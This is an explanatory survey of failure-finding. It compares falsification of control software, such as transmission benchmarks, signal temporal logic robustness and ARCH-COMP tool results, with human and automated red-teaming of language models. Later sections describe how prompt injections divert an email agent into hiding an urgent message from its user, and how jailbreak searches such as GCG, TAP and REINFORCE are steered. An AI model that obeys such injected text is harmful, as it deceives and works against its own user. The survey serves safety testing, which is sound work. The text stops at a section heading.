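# Automated counterexample search and human red-teaming as ways of finding AI failures

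## What is being compared

Engineers look for failures in AI systems in two ways. In counterexample search, a program tries one input after another, guided by a score for how close each one came to making the system fail. In human red-teaming, people try to break the system themselves. Engineers use both methods on control software, such as the code that chooses a car's gears, and on language models and agents (language models that act through tools such as email or a browser). They call the automated search "falsification" when testing control software and "automated red teaming" when testing language models or agents.

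### A car and an inbox

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) supplies most of the vocabulary. The system under test is the one whose failures the tester wants to find. It runs in an environment, and the tester can alter only certain parts of that environment. Each alteration is called a disturbance, or input. The tester picks a sequence of disturbances x, runs the system, and gets a record of everything that happened, written f(x). A requirement is a condition on that record, and a counterexample is an x whose record breaks it. The requirement usually concerns the environment as well as the system. For example, "the car shall not hit a pedestrian" is partly about pedestrians.

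A standard example in falsification research is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The tester controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. One requirement is that the speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes each drive by ten numbers, seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds. The simulator fills in the values between them. With full throttle for the first three settings and none afterwards, the car reaches 119.6 within the 20 seconds, which narrowly meets the requirement. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which breaks the requirement and makes that drive a counterexample.

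*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model example from a public contest. A user asks an email assistant to check for urgent messages. The inbox contains a marketing email, and the tester can write anything in a marked part of it but can't change anything else. The tester wants the assistant to mark a different email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user notices nothing. Prompt injection means planting an instruction in material that a model reads, to divert it from its user's task. The assistant must not obey the planted instruction, so any text that makes it obey is a counterexample.

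### Why nobody simply proves the system safe

The transmission is a hybrid system, which mixes continuous change with discrete switches. Speed and engine revolutions vary smoothly, while the controller switches between four gears. *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* describes the general form as a finite-state machine with a continuous system inside each state. One condition must hold for as long as the machine stays in a state, and another must hold before it may switch. The switching makes these systems hard to analyse. Even the basic question of whether a system can reach a forbidden state from its starting point is undecidable for many classes of hybrid system, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every system in the class.

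Formal verification checks whether a system meets a requirement by mathematically analyzing a model of the system. According to Abate and colleagues, a verification tool that finishes will report that the system satisfies the requirement, that it violates it (often with a counterexample), or "unknown", typically because time ran out. A falsification tool runs the system on chosen inputs and stops when one of them breaks the requirement, but it never proves that the system is safe.

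A counterexample is conclusive because anyone can replay it. ARCH-COMP, a yearly contest between tools for hybrid systems, relies on this. Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, describe a validation step that checks whether the inputs entrants submit really violate the requirements. A search that finds no counterexample does not by itself show that the system is safe. Corso and colleagues allow engineers to deem a system safe when no failure has turned up after "adequate exploration" of the possible disturbances, but that judgment depends heavily on what counts as adequate.

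The asymmetry also depends on the type of requirement. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, and one recorded run can refute it. A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens, and no finite recording can refute it, because the event might still happen after the recording ends. Adding a deadline solves this, since a single run can disprove "the car reaches its goal within 100 seconds."

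Falsification tools mostly treat the system as a black box, giving it inputs and observing its outputs, either because they have no model of its internals or because the internals are too complicated to reason about. Large neural networks are in the second group. Corso and colleagues note that engineers can verify some properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for this. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) similarly calls deterministic guarantees against prompt injection in the company's browser agent "challenging" and a complete solution unlikely. Testers search both kinds of system for failures because they mostly can't prove that failures won't occur.

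Attackers differ widely in how much they can see of the system they are attacking. In *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a contest on a simulated email assistant, entrants could not see the assistant's responses and learned only which of their objectives they had met. OpenAI's automated attacker can read the full reasoning of the agent it is attacking, which outsiders cannot do.

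### Any failure, the likeliest failure, the chance of failure

Corso and colleagues give a formula for each of three things testers may want from a search. In these formulas, ψ is the set of records that satisfy the requirement.

- Falsification asks for any x at all such that f(x) ∉ ψ.
- Most-likely failure analysis asks for the x that maximises p(x) among those with f(x) ∉ ψ, where p(x) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) of that sequence of disturbances in the real environment.
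- Failure probability estimation asks for P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], the share of runs that would fail if the disturbances arrived as they do in the world.

In the transmission example, full throttle throughout is enough for falsification, but whether anyone should worry about it depends on how people drive. Most-likely failure analysis would look for the most ordinary pattern of pedal use that still takes the car past 120, and probability estimation would measure how often the car exceeds that limit. This probability is the result that matters for certification, but estimating it takes many runs when failures are rare. If one run in a million fails, a million random runs will turn up about one failure. Engineers therefore use importance sampling, which draws dangerous disturbances more often than they really occur and then corrects the estimate for the difference.

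Only falsification can do without the distribution p(x), which is a large part of why it is so easy to apply to language models. Experts can model gusts of wind or drivers' habits, or learn a model from data. It is much less clear what the distribution would be for hostile emails, whose writers change their wording as soon as the old wording stops working. Nearly all red-teaming of language models, by people or by programs, is falsification. In the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, entrants could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers often would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

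### Who sits on a human red team

Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace red-teaming to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended. The practice spread to computer security and airport security before it reached AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds that there is still no consensus on the scope or structure of red-teaming in AI, or on the criteria for assessing it.

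In-house teams work for the developer, so they know the model and its earlier test results, and they can start before outsiders are allowed to see it. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe these teams setting the first testing priorities, and add that in-house teams may be the only option when intellectual property or legal considerations keep outsiders away.

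Outside experts bring knowledge that the developer lacks. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to fields such as the natural sciences and cybersecurity; for the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and with bias in pictures mattered more. Microsoft has set up a standing partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts called the External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar (2026) announced in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*. Experts' findings depend partly on which version of the model they test. Testing an early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, but the product that customers use may behave quite differently.

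Open competitions let in nearly anyone and pay for results. *LLMail-Inject* drew 839 participants and 461,640 submissions over two phases. The contest with the marketing email drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios (a scenario is one fixed test situation with a stated attacker goal) for $40,000 in prizes. Its host, the security company Gray Swan, has since repeated it several times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prize money for the company's new arena. The numbers of entrants slightly overstate the scale of these contests, because a small group of skilled people accounts for a disproportionate share of the successes. Still, *Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public find uses that experts never thought of, and failures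 that appear only in a particular language or culture.

The boundaries between these groups are unclear. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) also counts outsourced contractors, paid crowdworkers and unpaid volunteers among red teamers. A session may last thirty minutes or two weeks. The term "human red team" covers all of these groups, and a result from one may not hold for another.

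### Propose, run, score, update

Automated red teaming replaces the human attacker with a loop. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes one that starts with a task, a target, an attacker (itself a language model), a first attack and a limit of K attempts. Each round runs the current attack against a fresh copy of the task. A judge, which is whatever program, model or person decides if an output counts as a failure, then checks the outcome. If the attack didn't work, the target's own session produces a diagnosis of why, and the attacker uses that diagnosis and its past attempts to write the next attack. The search ends when an attack works or after K rounds without success.

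A falsifier for the transmission runs the same loop. An optimiser proposes ten pedal settings, the simulator runs the drive, and a monitor computes how far the speed stayed from the limit (the robustness value). The optimiser then uses that value to choose its next proposal. For decades the optimiser was a numerical algorithm. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced it with a language model that reads its earlier proposals and their scores, so the two loops now differ mainly in what they attack and how they score each attempt.

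In the loops above, an update changes only the next attempt. An update can also change the attacker itself, through reinforcement learning, so that it starts its next search more skilled. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's attacker this way. In each training round, the attacker receives a goal and a place to hide its text, tries drafts on the defending model, and submits a final version. Checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real adversary could not reach, and the attacker earns no reward for it. Otherwise, the defender runs on the submitted text. The attacker earns reward if the attack works, and the defender earns reward for resisting it and finishing its original job. Training then adjusts both.

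*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) separates a goal generator, an attacker, a target and a scorer. The scorer can be a language model, a fixed rule or a small classifier, but someone still has to choose which to use.

Most published red-teaming work is automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, collected 228 examples of red-teaming on generative AI, of which 190 describe automated approaches and 38 describe manual exercises. This count of publications is a poor guide to hours worked, since much in-house testing is never published.

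### Where the two domains part

Even if the loop is the same, three differences prevent lessons from control software from applying directly to language models.

One difference is the form of the requirement. The speed limit on the transmission is a formula, G[0,20](speed ≤ 120), which means that the speed must not exceed 120 at any moment in the first 20 seconds. The near miss described earlier goes past 120 shortly after that interval, so it counts as a pass. Corso and colleagues point out that ordinary language can express more, but that engineers often prefer logic because it is less ambiguous and a computer can evaluate it quickly. Requirements on language models are often a matter of judgement. Verma and colleagues give the example of invented detail, which may help a novelist but would be harmful in legal advice. A program can still check some requirements on language models, such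 as whether an email assistant called a forbidden tool. Such a check was enough in 7 of the 41 contest scenarios, while the other 34 needed a language model to judge the assistant's final reply, alone or alongside the check.

The input spaces also differ in size. Ten pedal settings with fixed ranges form a ten-dimensional box. Dividing each range into ten parts gives ten billion cells, which is far too many to visit, but a tester can work out what fraction of them a search has reached. The box is partly the tester's choice, since real pedals move continuously and someone decided that seven throttle settings and three brake settings were enough. OpenAI describes the places where its browser agent might meet a hostile instruction as "effectively unbounded". They include emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents and any page on the web. A tester could count the possible emails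 of a given length, but most would be gibberish, and the tester could not tell from the count how many meaningfully different attacks remain untried.

The last difference is in finding failures that nobody specified in advance. A search on the speed requirement will not reveal that the simulated car changes gear at a bad time, because the score doesn't measure that, but a person might notice. Ahmad and colleagues report that human red-teamers testing GPT-4o's speech features found instances in which the model, unprompted, imitated the user's own voice. Automated attackers can also produce surprises. OpenAI's found strategies that had not appeared in its human campaign, but these were new ways to cause a failure that someone had already named. Instructions can limit human testers in a similar way. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions to red-teamers ranged from "make the AI behave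 badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. A tester who is given such a list, and is perhaps paid by the item, has less reason to look for other failures.

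## Search objectives for hybrid systems

Searching by optimisation needs a number for how strongly each run meets or breaks the requirement, as *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) explains. If each simulated drive returned only "pass" or "fail", all the passing drives would score the same, and the optimiser would have no basis for choosing one set of pedal positions over another. For this number, most falsification tools use the robustness value, which they calculate from a requirement written in signal temporal logic.

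### From a formula to a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its simplest statements, called predicates, compare a quantity with a limit at a single moment. "Speed is below 120" is a predicate. Engineers join predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with two time operators. G[a,b], read "always", means a statement holds at every moment from a to b seconds ahead. F[a,b], read "eventually", means it holds at one or more of those moments.

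Write ρ(A, t) for the robustness value of a formula A at time t in a recorded run. The definition is recursive, so the value of a long formula comes from the values of its parts:

- Predicate: put it in the form μ > 0, and the value is μ at time t. "Speed is below 120" becomes 120 − speed > 0, so its value is 120 − speed.
- Not A: −ρ(A, t).
- A and B: the smaller of ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t).
- A or B: the larger of ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t).
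- G[a,b] A: the smallest ρ(A, t′) for any t′ from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] A: the largest ρ(A, t′) over the same interval.

"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of −ρ(A, t) and ρ(B, t). STL also has an "until" operator, whose value combines minimums and maximums. A run meets the requirement if the value is positive and violates it if the value is negative. A value of zero doesn't determine whether the run meets the requirement.

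For the transmission's speed requirement, the simulator samples the drive every hundredth of a second, which gives 2,001 readings in the first 20 seconds. Each reading gives a value of 120 − speed. The "always" operator takes the smallest value, which occurs at the highest speed. A drive that peaks at 112 therefore has a robustness value of 8, and one that peaks at 121 has a value of −1. The two full-throttle drives described earlier peak at 119.6 and 120.2, so their values are 0.4 and −0.2.

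Nested operators work from the inside out. Another ARCH-COMP model has five cars, and the tester drives only the first. One requirement, written G[0,70] F[0,30] (gap ≥ 15), is that from any moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the fourth and fifth cars reaches at least 15 within the next 30 seconds. For each starting moment, F takes the largest gap in the following 30 seconds and subtracts 15. G then takes the smallest of those results. If the largest gap is 16 in every 30-second window except one, where it is 13, the value is −2.

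Falsification then becomes a minimisation problem. The tool searches for inputs x that minimise ρ(A, 0) on the record f(x) and stops as soon as the value is negative. It does not have to find the lowest value, because a drive that scores −0.2 is as good a counterexample as one that scores −1.

*Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification*, a 2020 experience report, compared four optimisers and three objective functions on a set of benchmarks. It found that robustness values usually worked better than a plain true-or-false score. The best optimiser and objective depended on both the model and the requirement.

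The robustness value reflects only the worst moment of a drive, so a drive that touches 112 for an instant and one that holds 112 for fifteen seconds both score 8. Some tools can use an additive version that sums over time, but it doesn't always work better. Discrete switches cause another difficulty. For example, one set of transmission requirements is that the car stays in a gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. A small change in throttle often leaves the sequence of gears unchanged, so the score stays the same and gives the optimiser no direction for its search.

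The score also depends on how often the tool samples the signals during a run. FalCAuN, one of the competition's entrants, checks them only at intervals, and Khandait and colleagues report that the validators could not confirm some of its counterexamples because of how the signals behaved between those checks.

### The scale problem

Problems arise when a formula combines quantities measured in different units. One transmission requirement is that if engine speed stays below 3000 for 30 seconds, road speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. The formula is G[0,30](engine < 3000) → G[0,4](speed < 35). A drive violates this requirement if the engine stays below 3000 for all 30 seconds but the car reaches 35 within the first 4.

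In a drive where the engine peaks at 3600 and the car peaks at 38 in the first four seconds, the engine part has the value 3000 − 3600 = −600, and the speed part has the value 35 − 38 = −3. The formula negates the engine value and takes the larger of 600 and −3, which is 600. The drive meets the requirement because the speed limit applies only if the engine stays below 3000. But the score does not reflect that the car is already going too fast. It would still be 600 if the car had reached only 10.

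This can mislead a search. Suppose a second drive has an engine peak of 3500 and a car that only reaches 10. It scores 500, so the optimiser ranks it above the first drive, even though the first had already met one of the two conditions for a counterexample. Dividing each part by its own limit would reverse the order, with the first drive scoring 0.2 (600/3000) and the second 0.71 (25/35). But someone then has to choose a divisor for every quantity, and the score still reflects only the larger term.

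The tool ForeSee ("formula exploitation by sequence tree") treats the formula as a tree, with "if-then" at the top and the two "always" statements below it, and selects which parts to score numerically. It evaluates the other parts only as true or false, so it does not need to compare 600 engine revolutions with 3 units of speed. In the example, it could work on bringing the engine below 3000 without a score for road speed interfering, or the reverse.

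ForeSee chooses among the parts by Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries each branch, runs more simulations on the branches that have done well, and occasionally returns to the others. An ordinary numerical optimiser then adjusts the pedals. Choosing a branch uses up part of the simulation budget, and it doesn't help when a requirement has only one predicate, because there are no competing parts.

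### What each kind of search needs

Simulated annealing starts from one set of inputs and makes small random changes. It keeps any change that lowers the score, and keeps a change that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that the tool lowers as the search proceeds. For example, it keeps a change that raises the score by 2 about 61% of the time at T = 4, and about 2% of the time at T = 0.5. Early on, this lets the search leave a region where every small change raises the score. Annealing needs only a score, but a temperature that suits a score based on road speed will be far too low for one based on engine revolutions. ATheNA uses annealing on a weighted average of the robustness value and a score written by an engineer.

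Evolution strategies work with batches of inputs. CMA-ES, the only optimiser that ForeSee currently offers, draws each batch from a bell-shaped distribution, ranks the inputs by score, and then moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. It uses only the ranking, so multiplying every score by a hundred doesn't affect the search. The scale problem remains, because it arises inside the formula, before the ranking.

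Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that are slow enough to justify spending computation on choosing each input. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of every untried input and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the tool uses both to pick the input that looks most worth running. This works best when similar inputs give similar scores. Ψ-TaLiRo, a toolbox in the competition, offers two versions. ConBO-LS begins with 100 sample points and searches for violations of all of a system model's requirements together. Part-X divides the input space into regions and assumes only that the score is locally continuous, so it can handle jumps. It also gives probabilistic bounds on how much of the space fails.

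A tree search can also build the input itself. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) describes an earlier method that extends an input signal piece by piece in time, starting with simple signals and moving to finer ones. This helps when early decisions matter most, as when a car has 20 seconds to reach a speed of 120.

Surrogate methods replace most of the simulations with a model that takes less compute to run. The tool runs the real system a few times, fits an approximation, searches it for an input that causes a failure, and tests that input on the real system. If the real system doesn't fail, the tool adds the new run to its data and refits the approximation. ARIsTEO was made for systems where a single simulation takes hours. FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine as its approximation. FReaK learns a linear model, computes which states that model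 can reach, and then solves for the reachable trajectory with the lowest robustness value. All of these tools need an approximation that is accurate where the failures are, and a handful of runs may not provide one.

Kundu and colleagues' tool, FlexiFal, can fit a surrogate that is easy to read, a decision tree that predicts the robustness value from the inputs. Each leaf of the tree is a prediction, and the path to it is a list of conditions. If a leaf predicts a negative value, the tool draws random inputs that satisfy the conditions on its path and simulates them. If no leaf is negative, it starts from the leaf closest to zero. This version falsified 33 of 37 test problems. A version with a neural network surrogate falsified 14, partly because it could handle only simple requirements about reaching an unsafe state.

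The tree's conditions describe a region of likely failures, so finding more counterexamples takes few additional simulations. On a model of an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, FlexiFal used 400 simulations to find one counterexample and 500 to find fifty.

With reinforcement learning, an agent chooses the next part of the input after observing what the system has just done, instead of fixing the whole input in advance. The tester must be able to advance the simulation step by step and read its outputs along the way. The robustness value of a complete run is available only at the end, so it is hard to tell which step was responsible for the result. CRLFal, described by Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, rewards its agent at each step according to how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation.

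### Searching for failures that are likely to happen

The robustness value does not reflect how plausible an input is. Adaptive stress testing, which researchers first developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, also favors disturbances that are likely in the real environment. It usually uses tree search or reinforcement learning.

At each step the search picks a disturbance x_t, which has probability p(x_t | s_t) given the system's current state s_t. A common form of the cost, which the search tries to minimise, is

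C(x) = −Σ log p(x_t | s_t) + penalty,

where the penalty is zero if the run ends in failure and α + βd if it doesn't. Here d measures how far the run was from failing, and the robustness value can serve for it. The constant α is large enough that a run without a failure never beats a run with one.

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Among failing runs, the most probable sequence therefore has the lowest cost. This is the most-likely failure analysis that Corso and colleagues define, divided into steps. Suppose that two sequences of three wind gusts both end in a crash. In the first, each gust has probability 0.5, which gives a cost of 2.08. In the second, the gusts have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, which gives a cost of 4.82. The search selects the first sequence, with its three moderately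 unusual gusts, over the second, which has two ordinary gusts and a very rare one.

All this depends on a believable p and well-chosen weights. Until the search finds its first failure, the likelihood term favours ordinary conditions, where the system mostly works, and only βd counteracts this. If β is too small, the search may use up its budget on realistic runs without failures.

### The 2025 competition

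Seven tools entered the falsification category of ARCH-COMP in 2025: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, FReaK and Ψ-TaLiRo. Because most of them involve chance, the rules required ten runs on each requirement, of at most 1,500 simulations each. Khandait and colleagues also list results for uniform random sampling, which draws inputs evenly from the permitted ranges without using a score.

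The competition has two input formats. In one, entrants choose the shape of the signals. In the other, the fixed format, signals are constant between evenly spaced changes, which for the transmission come at most every five seconds. The results below are for the fixed format, where the tools search roughly the same space. Each cell gives the number of runs out of ten that found a counterexample, then the mean number of simulations in those runs. A dash means the report lists no result. FalCAuN doesn't support the fixed format.

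| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | FlexiFal | ForeSee | FReaK | ConBO-LS | Part-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 5 (406) | 10 (4.5) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (30.5) |
| Engine below 4750 for 10 s | 10 (18.8) | 10 (15.7) | 10 (81.8) | 10 (64) | 7 (136) | 10 (2.2) | 10 (13.7) | 10 (6.5) |
| Third gear lasts 2.5 s | 10 (1.5) | 10 (2.1) | 10 (11.3) | 10 (75) | 10 (2.3) | 10 (3.9) | 10 (4.1) | 10 (2.2) |
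| If engine below 3000, speed below 35 | 10 (157) | 10 (225) | 10 (177) | 10 (228) | 10 (56.8) | 10 (24.6) | 10 (305) | 10 (154) |
| Fourth and fifth cars regain a gap of 8 and hold it for 5 s | 0 | 0 | 1 (561) | – | 7 (477) | 10 (1,350) | 1 (1,387) | 0 |
| Fuel mixture within limits, power mode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (170) | 10 (1) | – | 0 | 0 |

Random sampling did surprisingly well. In this format, it falsified nine of the ten transmission requirements in all ten runs, and no tool needed fewer simulations on the third-gear requirement. It needed a mean of 18.8 simulations to falsify the engine-speed requirement, which implies that about one random drive in nineteen violates it. When failures are that common, an optimiser has few simulations to learn from before one fails by chance.

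Some of the optimisers' successes on easy requirements came from sampling rather than optimisation. ConBO-LS takes 100 sample points before its statistical model begins to guide the search, so its mean of 13.7 on engine speed came mostly from that opening batch. FlexiFal, by contrast, generates a set of runs to fit its tree before it looks for a counterexample, which probably explains why it needed 75 simulations for a requirement that random sampling broke in one or two.

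On the requirement with the scale problem, random sampling took 157 simulations on average, fewer than ARIsTEO, ATheNA, FlexiFal and ConBO-LS, although ConBO-LS shares one budget among all ten transmission requirements. ForeSee, which was designed for formulas like this, took 57. FReaK took only 25, even though it uses ordinary robustness values. It solves for the lowest value over everything its approximate model can reach, so it doesn't have to follow a misleading slope step by step. The scale problem seems to hurt searches that improve a drive by small changes more than searches that can survey the whole space.

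The tools differed most clearly on the speed requirement. Full throttle for the whole drive breaks it by only 0.2, so the counterexamples lie in a small corner of the input space. If a violation needed four throttle settings in the top tenth of their range, one random drive in 10,000 would meet that condition, and 1,500 drives would have about a 14% chance of including one. The need to stay off the brake would lower that chance further. ARIsTEO and ATheNA also failed in every run. FReaK needed four or five simulations. In the free format, FalCAuN succeeded in all ten runs, with a mean of 448 simulations. It tries only three throttle positions (0, 50 and 100) and two brake positions (0 and 325), so full throttle with no brake is among its few candidates.

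The choice of inputs can matter as much as the objective. Random sampling broke the first-gear requirement in one of ten runs in the free format and in all ten in the fixed format. It broke the fourth-gear requirement in three of ten runs in the free format and in all ten in the fixed format. These requirements became easy to break when the pedal signals could jump. In 2025, FReaK was the only tool to falsify the requirement for a steam condenser model, but engineers had earlier done so with a simple pulse generator, adjusting only the period of the pulses.

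The report's averages are easy to misread, partly because they leave out unsuccessful runs. In the free format, ARIsTEO falsified the requirement with the scale problem in five of ten runs, with a mean of 24.4 simulations, while random sampling falsified it in all ten, with a mean of 74.4. If ARIsTEO's five failed runs each used their full 1,500 simulations, it needed about 1,500 simulations per counterexample. Some listed means exceed the cut-off, so the entrants cannot all have counted in the same way. The counts also exclude computation between simulations, which is much of what FReaK does. Excluding it favours surrogate methods when simulations are fast, but is fair when one simulation takes hours.

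Other successes did not depend on a search objective. ForeSee found a violation of the fuel-mixture requirement on its first simulation in all ten runs, before it had any scores to guide its search, so these successes came from its starting point.

Khandait and colleagues declined to name the competition's winner because the entrants used their own computers, some left out requirements, and some tools needed tuning for each experiment. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues later used the competition's protocol to test their language-model falsifier on 21 requirements. They set only the signal format separately for each benchmark.

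### New entrants in 2026

The 2026 edition kept the same benchmarks and again named no winner. CRLFal and GLLMPro joined, and FReaK did not take part. With a budget of only 100 simulations per run, CRLFal broke the speed requirement in all ten runs, with a mean of 31 simulations. It broke the requirement about the gap of 8 in eight of ten runs, with a mean of 44 simulations, whereas FReaK had needed 1,350 the year before.

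GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to propose inputs, and shows it the requirement and the robustness values of earlier attempts. GLLMPro violated the speed requirement on the first simulation in every run. The prompts kept the original signal names, and anyone who reads "throttle" and "speed" can guess what to try. It had no such advantage on the fourth-gear requirement, where it took an average of 161 simulations, compared with 48 for random sampling. A language model seems to help most when a person would think of the failure at once.

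Khandait and colleagues' 2026 figures also show that ten runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate. ForeSee went from five successes on the speed requirement to eight, with no change of method described. Five successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

### The model that no tool has falsified

In 2025 the organisers added five synthetic models, SB1 to SB5, generated with a program called FalBenchGen to address the field's shortage of benchmarks. Each is a neural network that turns one or two input signals into one or two output signals. Entrants falsified four of the five that year, but nobody falsified SB2 in 2025 or 2026.

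SB2 has one output, b. At every moment in the first 18 seconds, b must either be above 90 or fall below 50 within the next six seconds. A counterexample is a run in which b is at or below 90 at some moment in that period and then stays at 50 or more for six seconds.

It is unclear whether SB2 contains a failure. Khandait and colleagues call it "an interesting challenge" for future editions, which suggests that they expect one, but they don't say that the model was built to have one. They say each synthetic model was trained on input and output traces that satisfy a specific formula. If that formula is the requirement, the network was trained on compliant examples and would fail only where it learned them badly.

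The results fit either reading, since falsification can miss a failure that exists, as *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) notes. The evidence on SB2 is also more limited than "no tool" suggests, because both yearly reports list SB2 results from only three tools and none from FReaK, the most successful tool on the speed requirement. Kundu and colleagues separately ran their decision-tree search on SB2, and it reached its one-hour limit without finding a counterexample. None of their 2,000 random runs violated SB2, but none violated SB4 or SB5 either, and tools have since falsified both.

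A more exhaustive search of SB2 looks feasible. Its single input ranges from 0 to 1 and can change at most once every six seconds over 24 seconds, so if the changes are evenly spaced, four numbers define a test. Trying twenty values for each would take 160,000 runs, which is far beyond the competition's budget but possible for a small neural network. This search would miss only violations narrower than the grid spacing.

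## Search objectives for language models

The robustness value is calculated by subtraction, so a car that reaches 119.6 is 0.4 short of breaking a limit of 120. No similar calculation gives the distance between a polite refusal and a harmful answer, so programs that attack language models use substitutes to guide the search. They may measure how likely the model is to give a particular answer, have a judge grade its reply, check what actions an agent took, or train the attacker with a reward. Any of these can give a high score to an attempt that caused no real failure, and a search that tries thousands of inputs is likely to find such attempts.

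### The likelihood of a chosen answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. A tester can pick an answer y that the model would give if the attack worked, and then search for the input x that makes this answer most likely. The search tries to raise

log P(y | x) = Σ log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}),

where y_t is the answer's t-th token. The chosen answer is usually just an opening, such as "Sure, I can help", in the hope that a model that begins by agreeing will go on to comply.

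The best-known search of this kind is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). It uses the model's gradients, which estimate how changing each input token would affect the objective, to shortlist replacement tokens, then tests the shortlist and keeps the best replacement. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so outsiders can run GCG only on models with published weights. With that access, the search can make progress even while the model refuses every time. If a new token raises the chance of the chosen opening from one in a million to one in a thousand, the objective improves a great deal, even though someone reading the replies would notice nothing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens.

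With an agent, the failure that matters is an action, such as sending an email. The agent acts by writing a tool call in a rigid data format, which is a long and fragile target for a search. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) instead targeted a plain sentence in which the agent agrees to do what the attacker wants. This worked better than targeting the tool call in a small comparison, but an agent can agree to send an email and then not send it.

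*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a search that met this objective without causing a failure. GCG found an input that made Google's Gemma 1.1 7B more than 60% likely to begin with the chosen opening, but the model then finished its reply harmlessly. A five-token opening has a 59% probability if each token has a 90% chance, whatever the model writes next. Geisler and colleagues call the objective inconsistent, meaning that a better score does not always indicate a stronger attack.

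An inconsistent objective can also make a model look safer than it is. The circuit breakers defence trains a model to produce incoherent text instead of harmful answers. On a Llama 3 model with this defence, attacks that optimised the likelihood of a particular opening to the response succeeded 2% of the time. When Geisler and colleagues changed the objective, the success rate rose to 50%.

### A score from a judge

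Geisler and colleagues propose a new objective, the average harmfulness score that a judge would give the model's replies to an input. No real judge is perfectly calibrated, but if each score equaled the probability that the reply is harmful, the average would be the probability that the input produces a harmful reply, which is what the tester wants to raise.

At each step, the search takes up to four replies and compares each one's score with the average of the others. If three replies score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the first is 0.75 above the average of the other two, while the second and third are 0.3 and 0.45 below theirs. The search then looks for token changes that make the first reply more likely and the others less likely. If the model refuses every time, all its replies score about the same and the comparison doesn't show which replies to make more likely, so Geisler and colleagues add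 a ready-made reply, such as the old affirmative opening. Their method still uses gradients, so it needs the model's weights.

Other searches need only the target's replies. In TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), one language model writes several variations of an attack, the program discards those that are off topic, and a second language model scores the target's responses to the rest. The best-scoring attacks become the starting points for the next variations. In Hofer and colleagues' version, the scoring model reads the agent's first response and rates from 1 to 10 how far the agent seems to intend to follow the attacker's instruction. An agent that considers the instruction before declining can score higher than one that ignores it, so the scores can guide the search even before an attack succeeds. But an agent that announces an action and never carries it out can also score well.

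On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG being unstable at practical budgets. TAP also used GPT-5 to write its attacks, so the comparison is weak evidence of which objective is better.

### A check of what the agent did

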